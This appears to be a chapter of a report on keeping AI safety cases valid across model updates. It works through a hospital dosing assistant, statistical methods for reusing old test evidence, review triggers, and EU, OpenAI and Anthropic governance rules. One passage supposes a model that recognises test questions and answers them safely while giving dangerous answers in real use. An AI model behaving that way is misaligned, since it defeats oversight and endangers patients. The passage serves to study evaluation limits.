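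A model revision can easily break those assumptions. Suppose the assistant recommends an out-of-range dose in 1 answer in 100 and the filter misses 1 in 50 of these, so that 1 answer in 5,000 is dangerous for this reason. If nothing else changed, the filter's miss rate could rise to 1 in 10 before the hospital reached its limit of 1 dangerous answer in 1,000. But if the new model also recommended out-of-range doses twice as often, the filter could miss at most 1 in 20. The hospital would need a joint limit on the two rates and reasonable estimates of both, but AI developers often lack such estimates.

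### Contracts between parts

Engineers can also divide the argument so that a change in one part does not affect the others. The Industrial Avionics Working Group, a team of aerospace engineers, divides software into blocks and gives each block its own module of the safety argument. For each block, engineers list what it guarantees and what it depends on. A contract matches each dependency with a guarantee from another block. If engineers rewrite a block and its guarantees still hold, the modules that rely on it should need little or no revision.

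Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat, in *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases*, applied the process to a fuel gauge system from the truck maker Scania. In their scenario, engineers add a display of the distance left before the tank is empty, and make room for it by merging the program that estimates the fuel level with the one that warns when fuel is low. The trace identified six affected items, including two requirements, the whole module for the low-fuel warning, and two tests of how the programs connect.

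The hospital could write a contract like this for its filter. The contract would guarantee that the filter blocks out-of-range doses, and this guarantee would depend on the assistant writing each dose as a single number of milligrams. The hospital would then have seen at once from the supplier's note about version 1.1 that the dependency no longer held.

The process works best for changes that engineers have predicted, because they draw block boundaries around those changes. Jaradat and colleagues also consider it impractical to match the argument's structure exactly to the system's, partly because evidence and teams do not divide along the same lines. An AI model poses a harder problem because engineers cannot divide its weights into blocks with separate guarantees, although they can put the filter, the drug list and the permissions in separate modules.

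### False alarms and missed impacts

A method for tracing changes wastes engineers' time if it flags too much and leaves false claims in the argument if it flags too little. In *Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems*, Kokaly, Salay and colleagues (2017) try to reduce the false alarms of a method they had shown to miss nothing. The method needs models of the system before and after the change, and recorded connections, called trace links, between parts of the system and parts of the argument. It marks each part of the argument "revise" if its wording may be out of date, "recheck" if it may no longer hold, or "reuse" if it is unaffected.

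Kokaly and colleagues use the example of a car's sliding door, which must not open when the car is moving faster than 15 km/h. When engineers remove a backup switch, the method marks eight parts of the argument for revision and four for rechecking. They assume that a revision takes twice as much work as a recheck, which gives a total of 48 units of work. If the trace links point to individual names within a claim, engineers need to revise only the mentions of the switch, and the total falls to 28. This saves about 40% of the work, but the result comes from one small textbook example and depends on the assumed amounts of work.

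Other techniques save work by relying on expert judgement. An expert can record which kinds of change each link is sensitive to, so that the method ignores the rest. If the door's software gains a new state called "stuck", a claim about what happens when the door is "open" needs no revision, but a claim about what happens when it is "not closed" does, because a stuck door is not closed. Experts can also mark some kinds of change as harmless, such as renaming a component, so that nobody needs to recheck the claim when they occur.

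Each of these techniques can make the method miss a real impact if the expert is wrong. In the hospital example, an expert might reasonably have recorded that a change of wording does not affect the filter, and the method would then have failed to flag the one claim that had become dangerous. Reducing false alarms is useful, but an AI customer who has seen only a few updates has little basis for deciding which kinds of update are harmless.

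The method also can't identify the new claims an argument needs when engineers add something to a system. It can only find existing claims that the addition affects. If the hospital let the assistant read patients' records, the argument would need a claim about mixing up patients, but no trace link could lead engineers to that claim because it would not exist yet. In more recent research, *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) extends the analysis to formally defined argument templates and cites other work that uses machine learning or natural-language processing to find affected parts.

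### What the work costs

The best-known figures on how much time change impact analysis takes come from Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk (2016), in *Practitioners’ Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software*. They interviewed 14 engineers at a company that makes industrial control systems, where developers fill in a twelve-question form before committing a code change. They concluded that a developer does about one analysis a week and spends one to two hours on it, or 50 to 100 hours a year.

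This may be too low. Of the twelve people who estimated an average, seven put it at four hours or more, which would mean at least 200 hours a year at the same pace. The estimates differ partly because some interviewees seem to have counted time spent understanding the fault. The hours also cover the effects of a change on code, documents and tests, so they do not measure how long it takes to trace a change through an argument.

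The engineers had less trouble with a change's effects on code than with its effects on requirements, documents and tests, especially tests it affects only indirectly. One developer, who told the interviewer "I am the judge," doubted his own analyses and had no way to check them.

A decade ago, engineers did most of this work by hand. *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 97 practitioners in 28 countries. Of those who answered the question, 56% analysed the effects of a changed safety case entirely by hand, and 68% did so for changed assumptions and operating conditions. More than a third said that in most or all projects they had too few trace links to determine the consequences of a change accurately.

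The survey also found signs that companies neglect the safety case. About 29% of respondents said that changes elsewhere had affected their safety cases in few projects or none, which is surprising for a document that refers to so much else. de la Vara and colleagues acknowledge innocent explanations, such as engineers writing the safety case only after the design has settled. But a safety case written that late can do little to guide the design and may only defend decisions already made.

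*Safety Case Maintenance*, by Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, reviews 65 papers from 2000 to 2020 and finds 26 approaches to maintaining safety cases. Fifteen identify only the parts of an argument that a change affects directly, and leave engineers to trace the effects through the rest. Most produce false alarms. Nine offer no guidance on updating the safety case, and only two measure the size of an impact. The reviewers consider one of these two, the sensitivity analysis by Jaradat and his co-authors, accurate but suitable only for hardware.

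The most serious gap for AI is that Cârlan and colleagues found no approach that deals with a changed assumption about where or how people use the system. An engineer has to check by hand everything that depends on that assumption. AI systems are especially exposed to such changes because staff can start using an assistant for a new purpose without anyone installing anything.

The review covers work only up to 2020, and newer proposals are designed to use engineers' time more selectively. Under the scheme in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), engineers label the parts of an argument they expect to revisit, and start there when the system changes. Software automatically reruns the checks that need few resources, and people review the complex or high-stakes claims.

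### Dependencies that nobody wrote down

All these methods follow recorded connections. Kelly and McDermid acknowledge that a GSN diagram contains only some of the dependencies in a safety case. For example, it may not show that one piece of evidence was an input to another, and engineers must work out such links before they start tracing. The method from Kokaly and colleagues is guaranteed to miss nothing only if the trace links are complete.

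The Ariane 5 rocket, which crashed forty seconds after take-off in 1996, shows the damage a missing dependency can cause. Its engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4, and the software failed when a 64-bit number did not fit into a 16-bit space. Jaradat and colleagues suggest that the engineers took the code's success on the older rocket as evidence that it would suit the new one, and focused on more complex parts.

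The hospital could make the same mistake. Its engineers found the problem with the filter only because one of them knew how it reads doses. Without that knowledge, they might have attached the words "version 1" to the test report alone, and the trace would never have reached the filter. Or they might have attached the words to the whole argument. The trace would then have flagged the filter along with everything else, but an engineer might still have cleared it because its code hadn't changed. Flagging everything protects against a missing link only if engineers then inspect the flagged parts well.

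Hidden dependencies are easier to find when engineers write down the reason for each clearance, so that a second reviewer can question it. If the reason given is "filter code unchanged", the reviewer can ask whether the filter's input is unchanged too. Engineers can also build the argument from a systematic hazard analysis. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) starts with unacceptable losses, works back to the unsafe actions that could cause them, and links each claim to a step in that analysis. When the system changes, engineers update the hazard analysis first and then follow the links to the claims. This helps them think about interactions between parts, though they can still overlook one.

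The hospital could also look for dependencies by experiment. If the filter blocked 30 answers when the pharmacists tested version 1 but only 2 when they put the same questions to version 1.1, either the model has improved or the filter has stopped working. This kind of check complements the diagram because it can reveal a dependency that nobody suspected.

Engineers can trace hardly any dependencies inside the model. They know what the filter takes as input, but nobody can list which of a model's behaviours depend on which others. The supplier's claim that only the phrasing has changed therefore needs its own evidence.

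## How much old evidence still counts for a new model version?

After tracing version 1.1 through the hospital's argument, the pharmacists find that their test report covers only version 1. The two versions are probably much alike, so version 1's 3,000 safe answers are still some evidence about version 1.1. The pharmacists want to know how many of the questions they must ask again. That number is easy to calculate once somebody has decided how similar the two versions are, but that decision is hard to justify.

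### The bound from a clean run

The calculation behind the original 3,000 questions works for a test of any size. With n independent questions and a dangerous-answer rate of p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n, and the 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. Testing 300 questions with no failures therefore supports a limit of about 1 in 100. The hospital's 3,000 questions give a bound of 0.000998, just under its limit. A claim of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 questions, and the pharmacists would have to repeat them after every update if old answers didn't count as evidence.

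Suppose instead that each old question counts as a fraction w of a new one. The hospital needs 2,995 clean answers in all, so it must ask 2,995 − 3,000w new questions and again get no dangerous answers.

| Weight w | Old questions count as | New questions to ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1,500 | 1,495 |
| 0.2 | 600 | 2,395 |
| 0 | 0 | 2,995 |

### Writing the weight as a power prior

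Statisticians express such a weight with a power prior. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution over the possible rates before the new results come in, and the likelihood L is the probability of the old results at each possible rate. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, gives the standard form, which in the hospital's terms is:

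π(p | old results) ∝ L(p | old results)^w × π₀(p)

π₀ is what people believed before any tests. For the hospital, L is (1 − p)^3000. Raising it to the power 0.5 gives (1 − p)^1500, which is the likelihood of 1,500 clean questions. Medical researchers read the weight the same way. According to *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials*, a weight of 0.5 on an earlier study of 200 patients amounts to adding 100 patients to the current one.

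According to the same source, the major criticism of the method is that the weight is difficult to choose. One response is to try several weights and see whether the conclusion changes, as *Handling Poor Accrual in Pediatric Trials* did with simulated trials. At the hospital, the conclusion ranges from no new questions to nearly 3,000, depending on the weight.

Giving old evidence too much weight measurably raises the chance of passing an assistant that should fail. An assistant with a dangerous-answer rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass the full test 5% of the time, but would pass the half-weight test of 1,495 questions 22% of the time. At full weight, the hospital would accept it without asking it any questions. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* concludes more generally that researchers who insist on strict control of false positives typically gain no statistical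 power by borrowing outside data. In its example, a children's trial borrows from an adult trial in which the drug did well, which makes the drug look better for children whatever their own results are. Similarly, the half-weight test relies on the assumption that version 1.1 resembles version 1 in place of 1,500 questions that the pharmacists didn't ask.

Reznik derives the best weight for a given difference between the old and new data. For a single unknown rate, N old tests are worth E new ones, where:

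1/E = 1/N + 2D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two versions' results differ per question. If D is zero, every old question counts in full. Otherwise, the old questions together count as at most 1/(2D) new ones. If version 1's true rate is 1 in 10,000 and version 1.1's is 1 in 1,000, D is about 0.00067, so the old questions would count as at most about 750 new ones even if the pharmacists had asked a million. The 3,000 they actually asked count as about 600, a weight of 0.2 each.

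This is only a rough illustration. Reznik's formula is most reliable for large samples, but at version 1's rate the pharmacists would expect less than one dangerous answer in 3,000. The formula is also designed for accurate prediction, whereas the hospital particularly wants to avoid underestimating danger. The larger problem is that calculating D requires the new version's failure rate, which the pharmacists are trying to find out. Reznik shows that a rough estimate of D is good enough, but also that giving full weight to a large, incompatible set of old data is far worse than using none.

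Using the new results to set the weight of the old evidence does not solve this problem when failures are rare. If version 1.1 answered 300 questions without a failure, the result would look compatible with version 1's record, but an assistant with a failure rate at the hospital's limit would usually pass a test that short too.

### What could justify a weight

The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 gives a record of past use no weight for a new version, because it accepts such a record only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, suggest that this is too strict. In their view, the old record is still relevant because a small change rarely makes a system much less reliable, but they concede that it is hard to say how relevant.

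According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), evaluators can often reuse task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of the workflow after an update, but they need new evidence for claims about the model's outputs if the model has changed materially. The hospital could therefore keep its 3,000 questions and its definition of a dangerous answer, which don't depend on how the new model behaves, and only collect and mark new answers.

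Some experimental evidence also supports reusing results. In *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied small programs that choose which part of a screenshot a model should inspect before it clicks. They tested two moves from one Claude model to a larger one, each on two benchmarks. In three of the four settings, keeping the old decisions about which programs to run worked as well as the best possible decisions. But no program clearly switched from helping to hurting after a model change, so the study could not test the case in which relying on old evidence would be dangerous. It also covered only one provider and only moves to larger models.

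The argument should state the reason for any weight given to old evidence as a warrant that reviewers can challenge. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) assess the evidence separately from the inference drawn from it. They convert r favourable and s unfavourable observations into an uncertainty of 2/(r + s + 2), which is less than 0.1% for 3,000 clean answers. This figure depends only on the number of observations, so it would be the same even if the model had since been retired. Doubt about whether the answers apply to version 1.1 belongs in the assessment of the inference, which needs its own justification.

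### Trusting that the new version is no worse

Engineers often believe only that the new version is probably at least as good as the old one, which is vaguer than giving the old evidence a weight. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, work out how much confidence in the new version that belief justifies. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a probability for every combination of old and new failure rates, which few assessors could defend. With conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the beliefs they can justify, then calculate the result under the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs.

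The hospital might be 95% sure that version 1's rate is below 1 in 1,000, and 90% sure that version 1.1 is no worse than version 1. In the worst case, the 5% and 10% doubts don't overlap and add up to 15%, so the hospital can be only 85% sure that version 1.1 meets the limit. If it were only 50% sure that version 1.1 is no worse, the 85% would drop to 45%.

Clean tests of version 1.1 do not improve this worst case, because the 85% could all lie at a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 and the other 15% just above it, and no feasible test could tell the two apart. Littlewood and colleagues find a similar lower limit on the expected failure rate, the chance that the new system fails on its next use. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system's failure rate is at most 0.001 and 90% sure that the new system is no worse.

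| Clean tests of the new system | Worst-case expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.00513 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 |

The first few successful tests greatly reduce the new system's expected failure rate, because they make it implausible that the system fails almost every time. Further tests can't reduce the expected rate below the 0.001 claimed for the old system. An assessor can remove this minimum by arguing that the old system may have no faults, which is credible for some simple reactor-protection software but not for a language model. The assessor can also lower the minimum by specifying a complete probability distribution for the old system's failure rate, and this removes it if the assessor is also certain that the new system is no worse than the old one.

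Even certainty that the new system is no worse than the old one does not justify using the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues give an example in which the old system's expected failure rate is about 1 in 1,000 and the new system then passes 100,000 tests. Using the old distribution as the prior gives an expected failure rate of about 9 in a million, but the conservative calculation gives 26 in a million. The conservative figure is higher because the new system could be mediocre if the old one was bad, and it takes more clean tests to rule out a mediocre system than a bad one. If the hospital uses a power prior at full weight, it makes the same optimistic assumption as soon as it starts adding clean tests of version 1.1.

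A weak belief in improvement can therefore be less useful than ignoring the old system. In another of their examples, an assessor who is 90% sure that the new system is no worse needs 100,000 tests without a failure to claim a failure rate of 1.14 in 10,000. With the simple bound, 40,394 such tests are enough to claim that rate at 99% confidence. The comparison is loose because the first rate is an expected value and the second is an upper bound, but it shows how many more tests a 10% doubt can require under worst-case reasoning.

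Worst-case reasoning can also be too conservative. Salako and colleagues consider a self-driving car that has a safe record in one city and moves to another. At first, more safe miles in the first city reduce the number required in the second, in some cases to zero. Beyond a certain point, further safe miles in the first city increase that requirement without limit. This happens because the least favourable prior allows for a car being extremely safe in the first city but slightly too dangerous in the second. Salako and colleagues expect readers to reject that belief as absurd, but nothing the assessor has stated rules it out. They advise assessors to look for evidence they have left out, and warn against picking the formula with the most favourable result.

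The strength of the belief should depend on what changed. If the hospital keeps the same model and adds a second filter that can only block answers, almost every dangerous answer that still gets through would have got through before. Salako and colleagues consider very high confidence reasonable for such a change. Fixing a known fault usually helps but sometimes introduces another, and Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious figure. Retraining gives no such structural reason for confidence, and newer models sometimes misbehave more than the ones they replace. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no one who had put a number on this belief in practice. Until suppliers publish a record that supports a number, the hospital has little reason to give old answers any weight after retraining.

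### "No worse than the last version"

The hospital could drop the fixed limit and claim only that each version is about as safe as the one before. Regulators in other fields accept such comparisons. Littlewood and colleagues cite French railway law, which requires that a change leave safety "at least equivalent", and the American rules for approving medical devices that resemble existing ones.

In a non-inferiority test, the tester chooses a margin δ, the largest loss they will tolerate, and must show with a stated confidence that the new version is worse by no more than δ. Lee and colleagues recommend this test when nobody can establish a correct answer to compare against. In their case study, an AI system replaces one of two people who score bids for government contracts. Two human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and a human paired with the AI was inconsistent 2.8% of the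 time. The margin was 5%, which is hard to defend. If it applies to the difference, as their formula requires, inconsistency could rise from 3% to 8% and the AI system would still pass. They also compare the margin with the 2.8% itself instead of the difference, which was −0.2 percentage points.

Lee and colleagues build the same comparison into what they call the continuous-evolution pattern, a reusable argument for systems that change often. Its main claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". Four strands support it:

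- a formal procedure controls updates and allows engineers to reverse them;
- tests show no statistically significant degradation from the previous version or another chosen system;
- safety measurements in use stay within limits set in advance;
- an audit trail records that people revalidated and approved the updated case.

The second strand's wording is weak because a small test will rarely find a significant difference. Suppose the pharmacists ask version 1.1 only 300 questions and get one dangerous answer, which is more than three times the hospital's limit. If the two versions were equally safe, a single dangerous answer among all 3,300 questions would fall in the new batch 9% of the time, so the result is not significant at the usual 5% level. A non-inferiority test avoids this problem by requiring the hospital to show that any loss of safety is small, but it doesn't reduce the number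 of questions needed. Version 1's true rate of dangerous answers might be zero, so showing that version 1.1 is worse by no more than 1 in 1,000 still takes 2,995 answers, none of them dangerous.

Reusing the current model's stored answers can reduce the new answers needed to compare it with a new version from two per question to one. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, consider a developer who chose the current model because it scored best on a set of questions. Luck probably inflated that score, so testers usually discard it and run both models on fresh questions. Chen and Li prove that the developer can safely reuse the score to test for an improvement, provided the developer committed to the method of updating before seeing the scores. The inflated score makes it harder for the new model to show an improvement, so reusing it does not push false approvals above the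 chosen rate.

Their test counts only the questions on which one model is right and the other wrong. If there are 12 of these and the new model is right on 10, a fair coin would do at least as well only 1.9% of the time, and the update passes. But version 1 gave no dangerous answers to the pharmacists' questions, so version 1.1 could not improve on it. The test could therefore never approve the update on that measure. The hospital could still use the test to check general accuracy.

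### A chain of small losses

A system can exceed its acceptable limit even if every new version passes a comparison with the previous one. Suppose version 1's true rate is 4 in 10,000, the hospital allows the rate to rise by 2 in 10,000 per update, and every update uses the whole margin. The third update brings the rate to 10 in 10,000, which is the hospital's limit. After twelve monthly updates it is 28 in 10,000, nearly three times the limit. A relative margin has the same problem, since twelve increases of 10% more than triple the rate.

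In practice some updates would probably reduce the rate, so a full year of maximum losses is unlikely. The argument still allows it, though, and a reviewer who reads one comparison at a time would miss it. Testing a margin as small as 2 in 10,000 takes about 15,000 clean questions per update. With 3,000 questions, the smallest margin the hospital can test is about 1 in 1,000, so a single update could use up the entire limit.

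The remedy is to compare each version with a fixed reference, such as version 1 or the original limit. The continuous-evolution pattern allows this, because engineers can choose version 1 as the comparison system and keep the limits on safety measurements fixed. If they reset either one after each update, small increases in risk can accumulate again. Measurements on the wards may also be slow to show the increase. At 100 dosing questions a day, a month of use would produce about three dangerous answers at the limit and about four after five of these updates, a difference the hospital could not reliably detect.

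Repeatedly borrowing old evidence creates a similar chain. At full weight, the argument for version 12 could rest entirely on version 1's answers. Halving the weight at each update makes version 1's 3,000 questions count as 1,500 after one update, 750 after two and 375 after three, but the pharmacists must ask roughly 1,500 new questions each time.

### Where the statistics stop helping

All these calculations assume that the test questions resemble the ones staff ask. Suppose 60 of the 3,000 questions concerned dialysis patients, and the hospital then opens a dialysis unit whose staff ask a fifth of all dosing questions. Sixty clean answers support an upper limit of only about 1 dangerous answer in 20 for those patients. Dialysis questions alone could produce dangerous answers at a rate of about 1 in 100 across the hospital's dosing questions, ten times the limit, even though the original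 run was clean and the model hasn't changed. The pharmacists can fix this by testing more dialysis questions, but only if they know that the mix of questions has changed.

A model that recognises tests is harder to deal with. Suppose it recognises a fraction q of the test questions and always answers those safely, but gives dangerous answers to the rest at its real-use rate, r. The test then measures (1 − q)r. If q is 90%, a clean run of 3,000 questions supports a limit on r of only about 1 in 100, and the pharmacists would need ten times as many questions to restore the original claim. If the model recognises every question, clean answers provide no evidence about r, however many there are. Nobody at the hospital knows q, and a more capable version may have a higher one, so the same clean run could be weaker evidence for version 2 than for version 1. *When benchmark inferences do not compose*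 mentions shadow evaluation, in which the new version answers real requests while staff continue to rely on the old one. This makes the test much harder to recognise, though somebody still has to check the answers.

Old tests also provide no evidence about an ability that the old model lacked. If version 2 can read a photograph of a handwritten drug chart and version 1 could not, the old tests will have no questions about photographs, and no weighting of the old results can make up for that. The pharmacists would need a new claim about misread charts and new tests to support it, but they can't write either until someone notices that staff have started sending photographs.

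## When must the argument be reopened, and who decides?

The hospital's pharmacists will not write tests for photographed drug charts until something prompts them to look at how staff use the assistant. An organisation can arrange such prompts in advance by planning to reopen the argument on a fixed date, whenever the system changes, or when a measurement shows that an assumption is failing. The table shows how each option would work for four problems at the hospital.

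| Problem | Review every six months | Review after each change | Review when a measurement crosses a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier announces version 1.1 | Up to six months late | Before staff use it | Only after staff have used it for a while |
| The supplier updates the model silently | Up to six months late | Missed | Caught if the update affects something the hospital measures |
| The hospital opens a dialysis unit | Up to six months late | Missed, unless the hospital counts this as a change to the system | Within days, if the hospital tracks the mix of questions |
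| A researcher publishes a phrasing that makes the model ignore a patient's age | Up to six months late | Missed | Missed until staff happen to use the phrasing |

A fixed review date is the only trigger that works when nobody knows anything has happened, but it can come late. Suppose an unannounced update raises the rate of dangerous answers to 5 in 1,000. If the update arrives at a random time between six-monthly reviews, it will go unnoticed for an average of three months. At 100 dosing questions a day, staff would get about 45 dangerous answers in that time, compared with about 9 if the rate were at the hospital's limit.

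Reviewing after each change avoids this delay if the organisation knows about the change. For example, RobotCorp takes away an updated agent's merge rights until it passes revalidation. Whether this rule applies depends on how the company has defined the configuration, and no one's definition would include a new dialysis unit.

### Indicators tied to a claim

UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products that Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, calls for developers to use safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a limit, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. For example, if a developer claims that its car almost never passes within 1.5 metres of a cyclist, the indicator would count how often it does. If the count exceeds the limit, the claim is false even if nobody has been hurt, and the developer has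 to correct the car or the argument. An ordinary performance figure isn't tied to a claim, so a bad result doesn't trigger this correction.

The hospital could attach an indicator to its main claim by having a pharmacist check 20 randomly chosen dosing answers a day, or 1,000 every 50 days, and reopen the argument if 3 or more of the 1,000 are dangerous. An assistant that gives 5 dangerous answers in 1,000 would trigger a review about 88% of the time, and one exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000 would trigger one about 8% of the time. The indicator is fairly reliable but slow, and the worse assistant would give about 25 dangerous answers in total over those 50 days.

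Indicators attached to assumptions can reveal a change much sooner. Only 2% of the pharmacists' test questions concerned dialysis patients, so the hospital could reopen the argument if such questions made up more than 5% of a week's total, or 35 out of 700. At 2%, it would expect about 14 a week and would almost never see 35. Once the dialysis unit's staff were asking a fifth of all dosing questions, there would be about 20 a day, and the count would pass 35 within two days.

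*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposes building such links into the safety case. Engineers identify where the argument is uncertain, monitor the relevant data during operation, analyse whether the data still support the claims, and respond by changing the system or the argument. Rules connect conditions to responses. If an aviation argument assumes light air traffic and the monitors record heavier traffic, a rule could remove the part of the argument that depends on that assumption, or assign an engineer to review that part. Removing it leaves the claim above it visibly unsupported, which is safer than keeping a false assumption, but an engineer still has to find a replacement. The paper is a short proposal with an aviation example and gives no evidence of how well such rules work in practice.

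### Approving changes in advance

Makers of AI medical devices in the United States can settle some of these questions before a change happens. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the modifications it expects to make, sets out how it will develop, test and install them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the plan along with the application to sell the device. The maker can then release a planned modification without a new application if the modification passes the agreed tests. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024.

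With such a plan, the hospital's supplier might have listed "changes to how the assistant phrases doses" as an expected modification. The agreed tests could have included running the filter on every way of writing a dose, and the supplier would then have had to fix the problem with the 250 mg tablets before releasing version 1.1.

US law also guards against small losses adding up from one version to the next. Makers of many medical devices get clearance by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If that older product has a change control plan, they must compare theirs with the version the FDA originally cleared or approved, not a version its maker has since modified under the plan.

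The approach is limited because the maker must know in advance what it will change. The maker can plan for new phrasing or retraining on more data from the same kind of patient. But it can hardly write tests for abilities it will discover only after training a new model, and those are the changes that most worry developers of frontier AI.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses a combination of dates, changes and measurements to trigger a review. Companies can voluntarily use the Code to meet their obligations under the AI Act. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to those obligations.

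The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* distinguishes lighter evaluations from full reassessments. Under Measure 1.2, companies choose and justify trigger points in advance, such as a certain amount of time or computing power, a new stage of development, wider user access, or a new tool. At each point they run lighter evaluations, which can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's standards for rigorous testing. Depending on the results, they may need to broaden their assessment or carry out a full one.

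In a full assessment, the company identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. It must do this before releasing a model, and it must send a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules. Measure 7.2 requires the report to list the foreseeable conditions under which the company's justification would no longer hold. These conditions resemble defeaters that the company writes down before anyone raises them.

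Measure 7.6 sets out when the company must repeat the full process and update the report. The general test is whether it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification. The Code gives these examples:

- one of the conditions the company listed has come about;
- the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, for instance through further training or new tools;
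- people are using the model, or building it into other systems, in a materially different way;
- the model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or near miss;
- new developments cast serious doubt on the assessment, for instance by showing that the tests don't reflect real use.

The last example would cover the researcher's newly published phrasing. If the company changes a model deliberately, it must finish the reassessment before releasing the change. Otherwise, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish after it becomes aware of the problem.

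Companies must also send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed or a more capable model is coming within a month. The second exception makes sense for a company about to file a new report, but it is less useful to a customer who stays on the old version.

The Code's "materially undermined" test is harder to meet than the rule Bloomfield and colleagues use for defeaters, under which any uninvestigated doubt leaves the top claim unsupported. Under the Code, the justification stands until the company has reasonable grounds to believe it has been materially undermined, and the company itself judges whether it has those grounds. The company must give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of confirming it, but does not need the AI Office's approval to carry on.

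The Code covers models, not the systems that customers build with them. The hospital could therefore invalidate its own argument by changing the assistant's permissions or drug list, even while the supplier's report remained up to date.

### Reusing assessments and the "similarly safe" rule

Under the Code, companies do not have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". This works well when engineers have traced the change through the argument and recorded why they judged each of those parts unaffected. The Code requires a changelog that explains how and why the report has changed. Kelly and McDermid would also want a reason for each part the company left unchanged.

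A company can save more work by showing that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It then needs no independent external evaluation for the risk in question, and if the rule covers every identified risk, it can skip the six-monthly update. To qualify, the new model must meet three conditions:

- the company foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise;
- the model scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless increases;
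- the company knows of no other difference that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk.

The benchmark condition compares only capabilities. Propensities, meaning what a model tends to do, come under the condition about known differences, and a company that has barely looked for a difference will not know of one. The Code partly addresses this by requiring a safety margin wide enough to account for uncertainty, but it doesn't put a number on the margin.

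The reference model must normally have been through a full assessment. A model that was already on the market when the Commission published the Code in July 2025 can also be used, provided the company knows it well enough and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. It is unclear from the Code whether a model accepted under this rule can become the reference for the next one. If it can, a series of "minor" increases could add up as the hospital's monthly losses did.

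If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. The justification for the newer model fails on the day the reference model loses its status, so the company may rely for up to six months on an argument it knows is incomplete.

### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with the Code and with California law. Its wording is looser than the Code's in several places.

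| | EU Code | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months | Send an updated report on the most capable models | Decide whether to update the report |
| No update needed if | Capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed | Capabilities "have not materially changed" |
| Lighter checks | Companies "will" run them throughout the model's life | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them |

The difference in the second row matters most. Letting the hospital's assistant write prescriptions would change what it can affect without changing the model's capabilities, so under OpenAI's wording the six-monthly check might not lead to an update. OpenAI also promises an update whenever something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, which might cover this case. The framework is a public summary, and the full version that OpenAI gives the AI Office may be stricter.

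The framework is clearer about who can change it than about who reopens the argument for a particular model. OpenAI's legal department decides which updates the framework needs, and two boards oversee the important ones. OpenAI refers readers to its separate Preparedness Framework for deployment decisions.

During 2026, OpenAI extended its checks to models still in training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, gives two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards, neither of which could be scheduled. One was a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The other was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's threshold for critical cyber capability.

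In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards. Several senior managers would review the documentation, and each could veto the run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则*, 2026). The run would pause automatically if staff did not acknowledge a high-priority safety alert in time.

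OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides safeguards into those for research, internal use and public release. A model must pass a review before it moves from one stage to the next, so wider access is a reason to re-examine the argument. OpenAI can also cut off the output of a model in the research stage within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This limits the harm the model can do while people investigate, but only after someone has seen a reason to give the order.

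### Anthropic's dated reports

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, periodically reports on the risks from all its models together. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, sets out the case on misalignment as eight numbered claims, several with subclaims. In one subclaim, Anthropic argues from experience with its earlier models that the current ones are unlikely to be severely misaligned. This applies old evidence to new versions, though Anthropic supports the same claim with three other subclaims. One draws on its experience with training processes it designed to be adversarial, and the other two concern how it trained the current models and assessed their alignment.

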